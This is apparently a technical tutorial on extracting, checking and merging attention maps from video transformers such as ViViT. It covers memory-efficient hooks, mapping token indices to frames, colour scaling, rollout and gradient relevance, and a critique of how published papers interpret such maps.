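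The model has to be in evaluation mode, which switches off dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen numbers to zero. Hugging Face's source code for ViViT, *PyTorch ViViT model* (2023), applies dropout after the softmax and returns the resulting weights. With a dropout rate of 0.1 in training mode, about a tenth of the saved weights would be zero and the rest would be divided by 0.9. ViViT's default rate is 0, so forgetting evaluation mode does no harm with that setting, but it can with other models.

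By default, PyTorch's built-in `MultiheadAttention` module returns attention weights averaged over all heads, which hides differences between heads that attend across time and heads that attend within a frame. Setting `average_attn_weights=False` returns each head's weights separately.

### Keeping memory under control

Asking for all the weights at once is expensive. One head has 3,137 × 3,137 = 9,840,769 weights. In the usual float32 format each number takes 4 bytes, so the 12 heads of one layer take

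12 × 9,840,769 × 4 = 472,356,912 bytes,

or about 472 MB. All 12 layers together take about 5.7 GB for a single clip, and a comparison of four versions of each clip multiplies that by four. Larger networks make this impractical. In a V-JEPA 2 network with 8,192 tokens and 16 heads, one layer takes 4.3 GB, and 24 layers take 103 GB.

Most of these numbers are unnecessary for a frame-to-frame matrix. With 16 time slices, each head's matrix has only 16 × 16 = 256 entries, so all 144 heads need 36,864 numbers, or about 147 kB. Also keeping the classification token's attention to every patch adds 451,584 numbers, less than 2 MB. It is therefore sensible to reduce each layer's weights as soon as the model has computed them and then discard the full matrix.

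A forward hook does this. It is a small function that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its computation. The following code attaches one to each attention layer, assuming that `inputs` contains the 32 prepared frames:

```python
model = VivitForVideoClassification.from_pretrained(
    "google/vivit-b-16x2-kinetics400", attn_implementation="eager")
model.eval()
maps = []

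def reduce_layer(module, args, output):
    A = output[1][0, :, 1:, 1:]           # 12 x 3136 x 3136
    A = A.reshape(12, 16, 196, 16, 196)   # head, query slice, patch, key slice, patch
    maps.append(A.sum(-1).mean(2).cpu())  # 12 x 16 x 16

for module in model.modules():
    if type(module).__name__ == "VivitSelfAttention":
        module.register_forward_hook(reduce_layer)

with torch.no_grad():
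    logits = model(**inputs).logits
```

After the run, `maps` should have 12 entries. If it is empty, the likely reason is a different version of the library. By July 2026, Hugging Face had rewritten the ViViT code to reuse the attention layers of the still-image model and moved the layers from `encoder.layer` to `layers`. With that version, code that uses the old names attaches no hooks and raises no error.

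The analyst can instead register a custom attention function, which Transformers then calls in every layer. The function can reduce the weights itself and return only the output. Hugging Face warns that a custom function receives no attention mask unless the analyst also registers a matching mask function. A missing mask makes no difference for an ordinary ViViT clip, where every token may attend to every other, but in a model that restricts attention it would produce weights between tokens that shouldn't be connected.

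For the largest networks, an analyst can even get the frame-to-frame matrix from a fused kernel, which returns the average of the value vectors weighted by the attention weights. The analyst calls the kernel a second time with the layer's real queries and keys, but replaces each token's value vector with zeros and a single 1 at the position of the token's time slice. The output for each query is then the total weight it gives to each slice. PyTorch allows value vectors to differ in length from queries and keys, although individual kernels have their own input restrictions.

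### Checking the numbers

Each query's weights should add up to 1, to within about a millionth in float32, though less precisely in half-precision formats. A larger deviation suggests that dropout is still on, or that the analyst saved the scores from before the softmax or removed the classification token before adding up the row.

This check misses several errors, because many wrong sets of weights also add up to 1. Catching these errors requires multiplying the saved weights by the value vectors and confirming that the result matches the head's output. In the earlier toy example of a bowling throw, the correct weights give an output of 2.8. Reversing the order of the three weights keeps the sum at 1 but changes the output to 5.1.

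For ViViT, the comparison has to use the output before the linear map that mixes the heads, where the 64 numbers starting at position 64h come from head h (counting from 0). The check is most useful when an analyst has recomputed the weights from saved queries and keys, because a common mistake is to forget to divide by √d_k. The rows still add up to 1, but the weights concentrate too strongly on the best matches.

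It also makes sense to run the clip with both the eager and the default setting and compare the label scores. The scores should agree closely but not to the last digit, because PyTorch's kernels can give slightly different results, according to its documentation.

### From token number to place and time

Both checks can pass even if the analyst has matched the tokens to the wrong parts of the video, because reordering the keys and values together changes neither the sum of the weights nor the output.

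That depends on the order in which the model lines up its tokens. Hugging Face's code flattens the grid of tubelets so that the column changes fastest, then the row, then the time slice, and puts the classification token in front. If n is the token number, with 0 for the classification token, the position of any other token is

slice = ⌊(n − 1)/196⌋,
row = ⌊((n − 1) mod 196)/14⌋,
column = (n − 1) mod 14,

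where "mod" gives the remainder after division. All three count from 0, with row 0 at the top and column 0 on the left. In the other direction,

n = 1 + 196 × slice + 14 × row + column.

For token 2,000, subtracting 1 gives 1,999, which is 10 × 196 + 39, so the token is in slice 10. The remainder 39 is 2 × 14 + 11, which puts the token in row 2 and column 11.

Converting this to the original video also requires accounting for the crop. In a 1,280 × 720 video, the central square starts 325 pixels from the left and 45 from the top, and each patch covers 45 × 45 source pixels. Token 2,000 therefore covers pixels 820 to 865 across and 135 to 180 down. If the clip starts at the beginning of the video and uses ViViT's usual sampling, slice 10 combines source frames 40 and 42 and spans 1.60 to 1.76 seconds.

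The subtraction of 1 applies only to models with a classification token. The values 196 and 14 depend on the model's dimensions and come from the checkpoint's settings.

### The frame-to-frame matrix

Let A(i, j) be the weight that query token i gives to key token j in one head. For time slices a and b, the frame-to-frame matrix F is

F(a, b) = (1/196) Σ_{i in a} Σ_{j in b} A(i, j).

The inner sum is the total attention weight from one token in slice a to all tokens in slice b. The outer sum and the factor 1/196 average this total over the tokens of slice a. Each row of the matrix shows how the attention from one slice is distributed over time.

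The table below shows the calculation for a small clip with two slices of two patches each. Each row is one query, and the last two columns contain its totals.

| Query | Early, left | Early, right | Late, left | Late, right | Total early | Total late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, left | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Early, right | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Late, left | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
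| Late, right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Averaging the two early queries gives (0.65, 0.35), and averaging the two late ones gives (0.40, 0.60). The early slice therefore places 35% of its attention on the late slice, and the late slice places 40% on the early one. Tokens from the run-up can attend forward in time to the impact because ViViT processes the whole clip at once.

Summing over the keys keeps each row adding up to 1. Averaging over both queries and keys would divide every entry by the number of patches in a slice, so a typical entry in ViViT would shrink from about 0.06 to about 0.0003. With the sum, perfectly even attention would give 0.0625 in every cell, a useful reference point for the colour scale.

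The classification token needs separate treatment because it belongs to no time slice. Video tokens can give it part of their attention, so the 16 entries in a row usually add up to less than 1. Dividing each row by its sum corrects the total but can distort comparisons between rows. Suppose the tokens of two slices each give 0.07 of their attention to the release. If one slice also gives 0.30 to the classification token and the other only 0.05, the rescaled entries are 0.10 and 0.074, although the original weights were equal. It is better to keep the attention to the classification token as a 17th column and to state whether the rows have been rescaled.

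Factorised designs need less work, but their saved weights are arranged differently. In ViViT's Model 3, the first dimension of the saved temporal weights has length 196, one entry for each spatial position, and the analyst averages over it. With 12 heads, each layer's temporal weights take only 2.4 MB.

At this stage, it is best to keep the matrices of the 144 heads separate, because the several ways of combining them can give different results.

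### Attention from the classification token or from one patch

Averaging over all the patches of a slice can hide the differences between patches that an analyst wants to see. In the miniature example, the late slice gives an average of 40% of its attention to the early one, but its left patch gives 60% and its right patch 20%.

The effect is much stronger with 196 patches. Suppose that the ball at impact fills a single patch, and that its token gives 90% of its attention to the release, while the other 195 tokens each give it 5%. The entry in the matrix is (0.90 + 195 × 0.05)/196 = 0.054. If the ball's token also gave 5%, the entry would be 0.050. An analyst would almost certainly overlook this difference, although it reflects the link between phases that the analysis is meant to find.

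To see such a link, the analyst can take the row of A for a single query token, leave out its weight on the classification token and arrange the remaining 3,136 weights as 16 grids of 14 × 14, which show the places and times that token attends to. For the ball at impact, the analyst finds the ball in the frames, converts its position into a token number and extracts that token's row.

Researchers should choose the query patch before looking at the maps. Each clip has 451,584 maps, one for each combination of 3,136 possible queries and 144 heads, and some will probably resemble the expected sequence by chance. A patch of empty lane from the same slice is a useful comparison. If its map looks the same as the ball's, the pattern has little to do with the ball.

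Attention is also harder to interpret in later layers, because tokens have by then taken in information from other tokens. By layer 8, the token at the ball's position may contain a good deal of information about the pins or the bowler, so "attention from the ball" means only attention from the token at that position.

Chereddy's bowling overlays use another view, the row of the classification token. Summing this row's weights over each slice gives a timeline of 16 numbers. This view is more directly connected to the label, especially in the last layer, but it contains no links between moments.

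| View | Queries | Numbers per head | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-to-frame matrix | all video tokens, averaged by slice | 16 × 16 | which moments draw on which |
| Classification token | the classification token | 16 × 14 × 14 | which places and moments feed into the summary of the clip |
| Single patch | one chosen video token | 16 × 14 × 14 | what the token at one place and time draws on |

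A column of A, rather than a row, shows how much each token attends to the ball. Each weight in a column comes from a different query, so the total isn't fixed at 1 and can be anywhere from 0 to 3,137.

### Drawing the overlay

An overlay enlarges each 14 × 14 grid of weights to the size of the cropped frame, converts the weights into colours and lays them over the frame. Each step can mislead the viewer.

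The model provides only one number for each patch, so enlarging the grid 16-fold means filling in the values between patches. The simplest method gives all the pixels of a patch the same colour, which looks coarse but shows the true resolution. Smoother methods, such as bicubic interpolation, fit curves through neighbouring values and produce rounded spots that seem to follow the outline of a ball, even though the model provided no such detail. Bicubic interpolation can also produce values below 0 or above the highest weight, which have to be cut off. The same grid applies to both frames of a tubelet, so a difference in the map's colours between those two frames would be an error.

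The colour scale matters most when a claim is about a sequence. The table gives made-up weights from the classification token to the brightest patch at three moments of a throw, with the resulting brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Moment | Highest weight | Brightness, one scale for the clip | Brightness, separate scale for each slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.020 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Roll | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
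| Impact | 0.002 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With one scale, the overlay shows attention mainly at the release. With separate scales, an equally bright spot appears at each moment, so attention seems to follow the ball to the pins, but rescaling each frame has produced this apparent sequence. Rescaling also makes a slice with almost no attention look as important as any other, because its small random differences fill the whole range of colours. Separate scales are acceptable for locating attention within a frame, but not for comparing frames.

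Jiang, Sun and colleagues handle this well in *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (November 2026). They trained a network to infer, without action labels, what action leads from one moment of a video to the next. They added a learned query for each transition, which attends to the patches of both moments and condenses the change into a short vector, called a latent action. They mapped the queries' attention onto the frames to see what the queries drew on.

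For each query, Jiang and colleagues applied the softmax to both moments together, so weights on the earlier and later moments are directly comparable. They then enlarged the 15 × 26 grids with bicubic interpolation and used one colour scale for each head and video, without rescaling individual frames or merging heads. They capped each scale at the 99th percentile of the weights across all transitions.

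Using a percentile prevents a few extreme weights from making everything else look dark, but it hides differences among the highest weights. A video with ten transitions has 10 × 2 × 390 = 7,800 weights, so about 78 share the brightest colour. Jiang and colleagues also raised the scaled weights to the power 0.8, which brightens the weaker ones, so a weight at a tenth of the maximum appears at 0.16. Readers can compare frames within a video because the same rule applies to all of them, but they can't compare heads or videos, which have their own scales. To compare an original clip with its shuffled version, an analyst would have to use the same scale for both.

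In the resulting pictures, attention often fell on hands, moving people and objects that someone was handling, and it moved as the action progressed. These pictures are more informative than separately rescaled frames, but they cover only selected examples and don't show what information the queries took from those places. When Jiang and colleagues built the same system on V-JEPA 2 instead of a video generator, the latent actions were slightly better for identifying camera movements, but they also contained a lot of information about the scene's colours. A bright spot on a hand could therefore reflect the hand's movement, its appearance or both.

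### Signs of misalignment

Several common mistakes still produce an overlay and trigger no error message. The examples in the table use token 2,000, which belongs in slice 10, row 2, column 11.

| Error | Effect on the map | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the last token instead of the classification token | everything moves one patch to the right, and the right edge wraps round to the left | token 2,000 appears in column 12 |
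| Ignoring the crop | the map stretches over the full frame, and positions move away from the centre | in a 1,280 × 720 video, the patch appears about 210 pixels too far to the right |
| Swapping rows and columns | the picture flips along its diagonal, so sideways movement looks vertical | token 2,000 appears in row 11, column 2 |
| Treating slices as frames | the map runs ahead of the video | slice 10 appears on sampled frame 10 instead of frames 20 and 21 |
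| Confusing queries with keys | the frame-to-frame matrix flips along its diagonal | "the impact draws on the release" becomes "the release draws on the impact" |

The shift by one patch puts the classification token's weight in the top left corner of the first slice, so a bright corner there that persists across unrelated videos is suspicious. An ignored crop is harder to spot, because positions near the centre of the picture remain almost correct and the error grows towards the edges. Swapped rows and columns cause no error message because the grid is square.

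To catch errors in place and time before examining attention, the analyst can change the pixels of a single tubelet in the prepared clip and compare the tokens entering the first layer with those from the unchanged clip. Tubelets don't overlap, so exactly one token should differ. For token 2,000, the pixels are in rows 32 to 47 and columns 176 to 191 of sampled frames 20 and 21, counting from 0. Painting a small square onto the original video instead also tests the resizing and cropping, although resizing may slightly change neighbouring tokens.

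Confusing queries with keys requires a different check, because the error reverses the direction of attention rather than misplacing tokens. In the weights that Transformers and PyTorch return, each row belongs to a query and each column to a key, so each row adds up to 1 and the columns generally don't. In the miniature example, the flipped frame-to-frame matrix has the rows (0.65, 0.40) and (0.35, 0.60), which add up to 1.05 and 0.95. In ViViT, the sum must include the attention to the classification token, or even a correct matrix will fail this check.

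## Combining heads and layers into one map

ViViT-B produces 144 frame-to-frame matrices for each clip, one per head in each layer. For ten clips in four versions each, there are 5,760 matrices to inspect. Most published maps therefore merge heads, layers or both. Every method of merging loses information, and two methods can highlight different parts of the same clip, so the right choice depends on what the analyst wants to find out.

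### A single head or the last layer

The simplest option is to show one head. Its weights are the ones the model used, and an analyst can later remove that head to test whether it mattered. However, with many heads to choose from, one may look meaningful by chance. If each of the 144 heads independently has a 1-in-50 chance of accidentally resembling an orderly progression from run-up to impact, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. An analyst should therefore choose the head on one set of clips and report its maps on another.

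Another option is to show only the last layer, because its classification token goes to the classifier. By that layer, however, each token no longer represents a single place in the video.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a small text model with six layers of eight heads. The model had to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then ranked the words by this change and by the classification token's attention, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the examples they displayed, the attention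 weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

### Averages and maxima

Averaging over heads gives each layer one matrix:

A(i, j) = (1/12) Σ_h A_h(i, j),

where A_h is the matrix of head h. Rows still add up to 1, and random fluctuations in individual heads partly cancel. But so do real differences between heads. The table shows two made-up heads, one attending mainly backwards in time and the other forwards, with the release as the query.

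| | Run-up | Release | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward head | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Forward head | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.425 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

If one head attends to the run-up and another to the impact, their mean can be symmetric, the same row that two heads attending equally to both would produce. If direction in time matters, averaging the backward and forward heads separately is better.

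Taking the maximum preserves a strong link that only one head makes, which an average over 12 heads would shrink to a twelfth of its size. But it also preserves accidents, so a cell with a 5% chance of being bright by accident in any one head has a 46% chance of being bright in the maximum over 12 independent heads. The entries also no longer represent shares of a total, since the maxima in the table add up to 1.75 rather than 1.

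Averaging over layers as well is harder to justify. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that it blurs the signal and ignores the different roles of layers, since tokens accumulate context with each layer.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace attention in the upper layers back to the input. Rollout treats every layer as if it mixed tokens in fixed proportions. For each layer l, they average the heads and compute

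Â_l = (A_l + I)/2,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again. For ViViT-B, the rollout is then the product

R = Â_12 Â_11 … Â_1.

The example below shows the calculation with two layers and two time slices. The first layer uses the frame-to-frame matrix of the miniature clip from the previous section. Rows are queries, with the early slice first, and semicolons separate the rows.

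A_1 = (0.65, 0.35; 0.40, 0.60), so Â_1 = (0.825, 0.175; 0.20, 0.80)

A_2 = (0.50, 0.50; 0.20, 0.80), so Â_2 = (0.75, 0.25; 0.10, 0.90)

R = Â_2 Â_1 = (0.669, 0.331; 0.263, 0.738)

According to the rollout, the late slice gets about 26% of its content from the early slice. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains such an entry as a sum over paths through the network. One path reaches the early slice in the second layer and stays there in the first, contributing 0.10 × 0.825 = 0.0825. The other stays in the late slice in the second layer and reaches the early one in the first, contributing 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. Matrix multiplication adds up all the paths.

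The order of multiplication matters. Computing Â_1Â_2 instead of Â_2Â_1 gives 0.230 for the same entry, and the rows still add up to 1, so checking the row sums doesn't reveal the mistake. The mistake is easy to make when copying formulas because Chefer and colleagues write the product with the first matrix on the left but number layers from the output down to the input.

#### Why the tokens come before the slices

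Reducing every layer to a 16 × 16 matrix before multiplying, as in the example, generally gives a different answer from multiplying the full matrices first, because it treats every token in a slice as having the same history.

In the miniature clip, the late left token gave 60% of its attention to the early slice in the first layer, and the late right token gave 20%. Suppose that both late tokens attend only to the late left token in the second layer. A rollout of the individual tokens gives the early slice a 25% share in the late slice. If both attend only to the late right token instead, the share is 15%. A rollout of the slice matrices gives 20% in both cases, because the late slice attends entirely to itself in the second layer either way. If the left token covered the ball and the right one covered empty lane, the slice rollout could not distinguish a model that follows the ball from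 one that doesn't.

Token-level rollout is practical for ViViT. A head-averaged matrix of 3,137 × 3,137 weights takes 39 MB, and a hook can multiply it into a running product after each layer and then discard it. The classification token must stay in the matrix until the end, because information can pass between moments through it. The analyst can then sum the final product over slices, or take the classification token's row for an overlay.

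#### What rollout leaves out

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. It also weights residual connections and attention equally in every layer, regardless of the vectors' sizes. Over 12 layers, the path that runs only through residual connections therefore gets a weight of (1/2)¹², or 1/4,096, even if a token passes through the network almost unchanged.

Repeated multiplication also makes the rows more alike. If 12 layers alternated between the two matrices in the example, the final rows would be (0.445, 0.555) and (0.440, 0.560). The early and late slices would seem to draw on the clip in almost the same way, although their rows differ clearly in every layer. A full rollout is therefore better suited to analyzing the classification token than to comparing moments in the clip.

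Rollout also produces the same map for every label. If a model assigns a probability of 0.88 to "Moving something and something closer to each other" and most of the rest to the opposite label, rollout can't show which frames supported which label. Chefer and colleagues add that contributions for and against a label can combine into a high score when they should cancel.

In Abnar and Zuidema's test, rollout did much better than the last layer's attention, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.29. But first-layer attention reached 0.69 without any multiplication. Rollout's advantage over last-layer attention was small in a second model, DistilBERT, which classified the sentiment of sentences. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with the gradient for each input word, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word. The correlation was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09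 for last-layer attention, so neither was a good guide to which words mattered. They advise caution because of rollout's simplifying assumptions.

They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow from a token to each input. In the two-layer example, the flow from the late slice to the early input is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, because the narrowest pipe limits each path. Flow agreed better with input gradients in the verb task (0.61 against 0.54 for rollout) but was no better at predicting the effect of replacing words. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) presents both methods as better approximations than raw attention. Flow is hardly practical for ViViT, though, because computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens and the square of the number of layers. One clip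 would take roughly 10¹⁶ steps.

### Relevance for a particular label

Chefer and colleagues make the map depend on the label by adding two quantities to each attention weight. The first is its gradient, which measures how much the label's score would change if the weight rose slightly. The second is its relevance. To find this, they assign a total of 1 to the chosen label and distribute it backwards through the network according to how much each part contributed, with a correction that keeps the total constant. For each layer they compute

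Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺,

where ∇A contains the gradients, R now stands for the relevance, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign means that negative products become 0. They then multiply the layers' matrices as in rollout and read off the classification token's row.

The next table works through an example with one layer and two heads. It leaves out the identity matrix and uses the attention weight in place of the relevance. The query is the classification token. For simplicity, the gradients for the opposite label, "away", have the same size and the reverse sign.

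| | Early frames | Late frames |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: weight | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Head 1: gradient for "closer" | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Head 2: weight | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Head 2: gradient for "closer" | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Mean weight | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Map for "closer" | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Map for "away" | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The mean weights slightly favour the late frames, but the evidence for "closer" comes mainly from the early ones. Comparing the maps for two labels that swap when the video is reversed is a more specific test than a single map of where attention went.

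For ViViT's joint-attention design, the method also has the advantage of leaving last-layer attention among the video tokens out of the map. This attention can't affect the label, so its gradients are exactly zero. Averages and maxima that include the last layer count it in full.

The method hides evidence against a label. In the table, head 1's attention to the late frames lowers the score for "closer", but the map for that label doesn't show it. The entries are also no longer shares of 1, so a brighter map for one clip than for another doesn't mean that attention mattered more. Running the method also requires letting PyTorch compute gradients, which `torch.no_grad()` in the earlier code prevents, and keeping the attention weights of all the layers in memory until the backward pass.

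Chefer and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms earlier ones on image segmentation, on tests that disturb parts of an image, and on a text task in which people had marked the decisive passages. These benchmarks contain no video, so they don't show how well the method ranks moments in time. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, gives the same reason for going beyond rollout: a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class.

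### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Gradients are unnecessary if the question is only how much one token adds to another within a layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiply each attention weight α by the vector that it scales and measure the length of the result:

‖α f(x)‖, with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O.

Here x is the token as it enters attention (after layer normalisation in ViViT), W_V and b_V produce its value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the linear map that mixes the heads. Suppose a token gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch of empty lane whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to the ball, whose transformed vector has length 2. The lane contributes 0.06 and the ball 0.2, so the ball contributes more than three times as much, although its weight is a sixth of the lane's.

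Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, a text model with 12 layers of 12 heads, tokens with large attention weights often contribute little. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, the token that marks the end of a passage received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be short where the weights were high (rank correlation −0.69), which kept its contribution small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so correcting for vector length matters most for a few special tokens.

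They also tested whether attention in a German-to-English translation model could show which words correspond. In the best layer, using lengths instead of weights reduced the alignment error from 29.8 to 25.0. The choice of layer mattered far more, since the average error across layers was 68.5 with weights and 60.4 with lengths. Correcting for the values may therefore help very little if the analyst picks an unsuitable layer.

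To combine heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors first and measure the length afterwards:

‖Σ_h α_h f_h(x)‖.

If two heads add equal and opposite vectors, the vectors sum to 0, as they do in the network, but averaging the heads' attention weights would show a strong link. For a frame-to-frame matrix, the analyst can add up the vectors of each slice before measuring the length of the sum. This takes much less memory than storing 768 numbers for every pair of tokens, which would need about 30 GB per layer in ViViT.

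A vector's length is still an imperfect measure of its importance. A long vector can change numbers that the classifier never uses, and length doesn't reflect what the MLP and later layers do with the result.

### What researchers have read from maps of video

Published papers on video transformers have mostly used the simpler methods. Bertasius and colleagues applied rollout to TimeSformer on Something-Something v2 and showed the results in two panels. They concluded that the model learns to attend to the relevant regions to perform complex spatiotemporal reasoning. For example, they said it focuses on the configuration of the hand when it is visible, and on the object alone when it isn't.

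The second observation describes the pictures fairly, but the pictures alone don't establish the first. A model that recognises hands in single frames could produce the same overlay, and the shuffle tests showed that much of the public TimeSformer's accuracy doesn't depend on frame order. Rollout on TimeSformer also involves an extra choice, because each layer has separate steps for time and space, and the analyst has to multiply both into the product.

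In *VidTr*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) applied rollout to another transformer that separates attention across time (temporal) from attention within frames (spatial). They concluded that spatial attention focuses on informative regions, while temporal attention skips repetitive frames. Comparing layers 4, 8 and 12, they found that spatial attention grew stronger with depth and that early temporal attention picked out no meaningful moments. But rollout itself produces some change with depth. Under the standard formula, a token keeps at least 1/16 of its weight on itself after four layers, but that minimum falls to 1/4,096 after 12.

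They also compared VidTr with I3D, a convolutional network, on a video of someone catching fish. I3D responded to the water and the people sitting behind, and labelled the video "sailing". VidTr labelled it correctly, and its map covered the regions involved in the action. The comparison plausibly explains one error, but it is not evidence that VidTr uses frame order.

Zhang and colleagues' accuracy results are firmer evidence of what VidTr can do than their maps. VidTr was 26.0 points more accurate than I3D on "making a cake", which I3D often confused with eating one, and 21.7 points less accurate on "shaking head". They concluded that VidTr is better than I3D at long-term context and worse at fast local motion.

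A smaller version of VidTr uses the attention weights to choose which time steps to keep, retaining those whose temporal attention is most uneven. It reached 75.7% accuracy on Kinetics-400, against 74.9% for a version that averages neighbouring steps and 77.7% for the full model. Choosing steps by uneven attention therefore seems to work slightly better than treating them all alike, though a gain of 0.8 points is little evidence about whether the model follows a sequence.

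In *Self-supervised Video Transformer*, Ranasinghe, Naseer and colleagues (2021) trained a network, SVT, without labels and mapped the classification token's attention in the last layer. They showed these maps for four frames from each of two randomly selected videos, next to maps from DINO, a network trained on still images. DINO's attention was scattered over several objects, while SVT's fell on a crawling baby and on a person walking on their hands. Random selection makes these examples more credible than hand-picked ones, but they come from only two videos.

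Ranasinghe and colleagues took the maps as a sign that SVT learns to attend to motion. But in both videos the moving figure is also the most conspicuous object, so the maps can't show whether SVT attends to motion or appearance. A linear classifier on SVT's frozen features reached 68.1% on Kinetics-400 but only 18.3% on Something-Something v2, where motion matters more. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest that the difference between the datasets may explain the drop, since SVT was trained only on Kinetics. Even so, the result gives little support to a strong claim about motion.

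The most informative example for choosing a method is a pain-detection paper, *Fully-attentive and interpretable* (Fiorentini, Onal Ertugrul and Salah, 2022). The paper calls its model a ViViT, but it is an image transformer that receives four consecutive frames arranged in a 2 × 2 grid. The paper maps one correctly classified sample in three ways. Individual heads in the last layer covered areas such as the closed eyes and the lowered brow, and one covered most of the face. The maximum over those heads was strongest on the forehead and cheeks. A rollout using maxima highlighted the inner brow, the corners of the lips and the cheeks.

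Fiorentini and colleagues considered the rollout map plausible because research on facial expressions links these areas to pain. But the two merged maps differ at the forehead and lips for the same model and sample, and a match with expert expectations doesn't show which map reflects the prediction. The maps also don't show that the model used changes over time. The best four-frame model and the best single-frame model both had an F1 score of 0.55.

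| Model | Method | Examples displayed | Measurements on the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | rollout | two panels | none |
| VidTr | rollout, including a comparison of three layers | selected examples, including one fishing video | none |
| SVT | classification token in the last layer | two videos, four frames each | none |
| Pain detection | single heads, last-layer maximum, rollout with maxima | one sample of four frames | none |

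### Newer methods and choosing between them

Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026) note in *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* that attention maps are still a common way to show which frames or patches contributed to a prediction. They list two successors from 2025. LeGrad uses gradients, like Chefer and colleagues' approach, and applies to vision transformers in general. STAA (spatio-temporal attention attribution) is specifically for video transformers.

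Yoshiyama and colleagues don't use attention to explain their model's predictions, although the model contains a transformer with a classification token. They score each six-second segment of a video by its similarity to thousands of phrases, such as "dissolve some miso and add it to the soup", and the transformer predicts the dish from the sequence of scores. To measure a phrase's importance, they set its score to 0 in every segment and record how much the probability of the correct dish falls.

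This avoids having to merge heads and layers, and it measures a change in the prediction itself. But removing a phrase from the whole video doesn't show when the phrase mattered. The largest effect for a video of miso soup was also only about 0.007, perhaps because the evidence was spread over several steps. A merged attention map can at least distinguish moments if the merging method suits the question.

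| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What does this head attend to? | the head's own matrix | easy to pick a head that fits by chance |
| Which moments does a layer connect on average? | mean over heads | backward and forward attention blur together |
| Does any head connect these two moments? | maximum over heads, then a look at the head responsible | accidental peaks |
| Which inputs could have reached the classification token through attention? | rollout of the tokens | same map for every label; ignores values and MLPs |
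| Which attention supported this label and not its opposite? | gradient-weighted relevance, once for each label | drops evidence against the label |
| How much does each moment add to a token in this layer? | value-weighted attention | a large contribution may not affect the label |

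## Reading temporal patterns and ruling out the ordinary explanations

In the frame-to-frame matrix of a bowling clip, the slices that show the impact may attend strongly to those that show the release. This could happen because the model follows the throw, because a head always attends a fixed number of slices back, or because a patch of background receives attention from the whole clip. These explanations predict different matrices when the clip changes, so an analyst can test them with altered clips. The simplest test compares the matrix with perfectly even attention and requires no new clips.

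### What even attention looks like

With even attention, each of the 16 slices receives 1/16, or 0.0625. To measure how far a head reaches in time, the analyst can rescale the rows to leave out the classification token and compute the mean temporal distance,

D = (1/16) Σ_a Σ_b F(a, b) |a − b|,

where F(a, b) is the share of attention that slice a gives to slice b. For even attention over n slices, D equals (n² − 1)/(3n), which is 255/48, or 5.3 slices, when n is 16. With ViViT's usual sampling, that is 0.85 seconds. A mean distance of five slices may sound like a link between distant phases, but a head without any preference produces it too.

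The baseline also differs between rows. Evenly spread attention has a mean distance of 7.5 slices from the first or last slice, but only 4.0 from the middle two. Attention from the run-up and the impact therefore seems to reach further across the clip than attention from the phases between them, because they are at its ends.

A measure of concentration complements distance. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, used

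C = 1 − H/log 16, with H = −Σ p log p,

where the p are the 16 weights in a row. Even attention gives 0. Attention split equally over eight slices gives 0.25, over four 0.5 and over two 0.75, and a single slice gives 1. The number doesn't depend on which slices receive the attention, so it can't replace the matrix.

Ha and colleagues computed the concentration at each spatial position and then averaged the results, and the order matters. If half the patches of a slice attend only to slice 3 and the other half only to slice 12, every patch has a concentration of 1. Averaging the patches' attention first gives a row with two entries of 0.5, which has a concentration of 0.75.

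### Five common patterns

| Pattern | Tempting reading | Dullest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong diagonal | the model studies each moment closely | patches attend to similar or nearby patches in their own slice |
| Band beside the diagonal | the model tracks movement | the head attends at a fixed distance, or neighbouring frames look alike |
| Regular stripes | the model detects a rhythm in the action | the stripes come from the position embeddings |
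| Bright column | the slice is a key moment | one token attracts surplus attention, or the head favours the first slice |
| Near-uniform rows | the model takes in the whole clip | the head has no preference, or averaging has cancelled its preferences |

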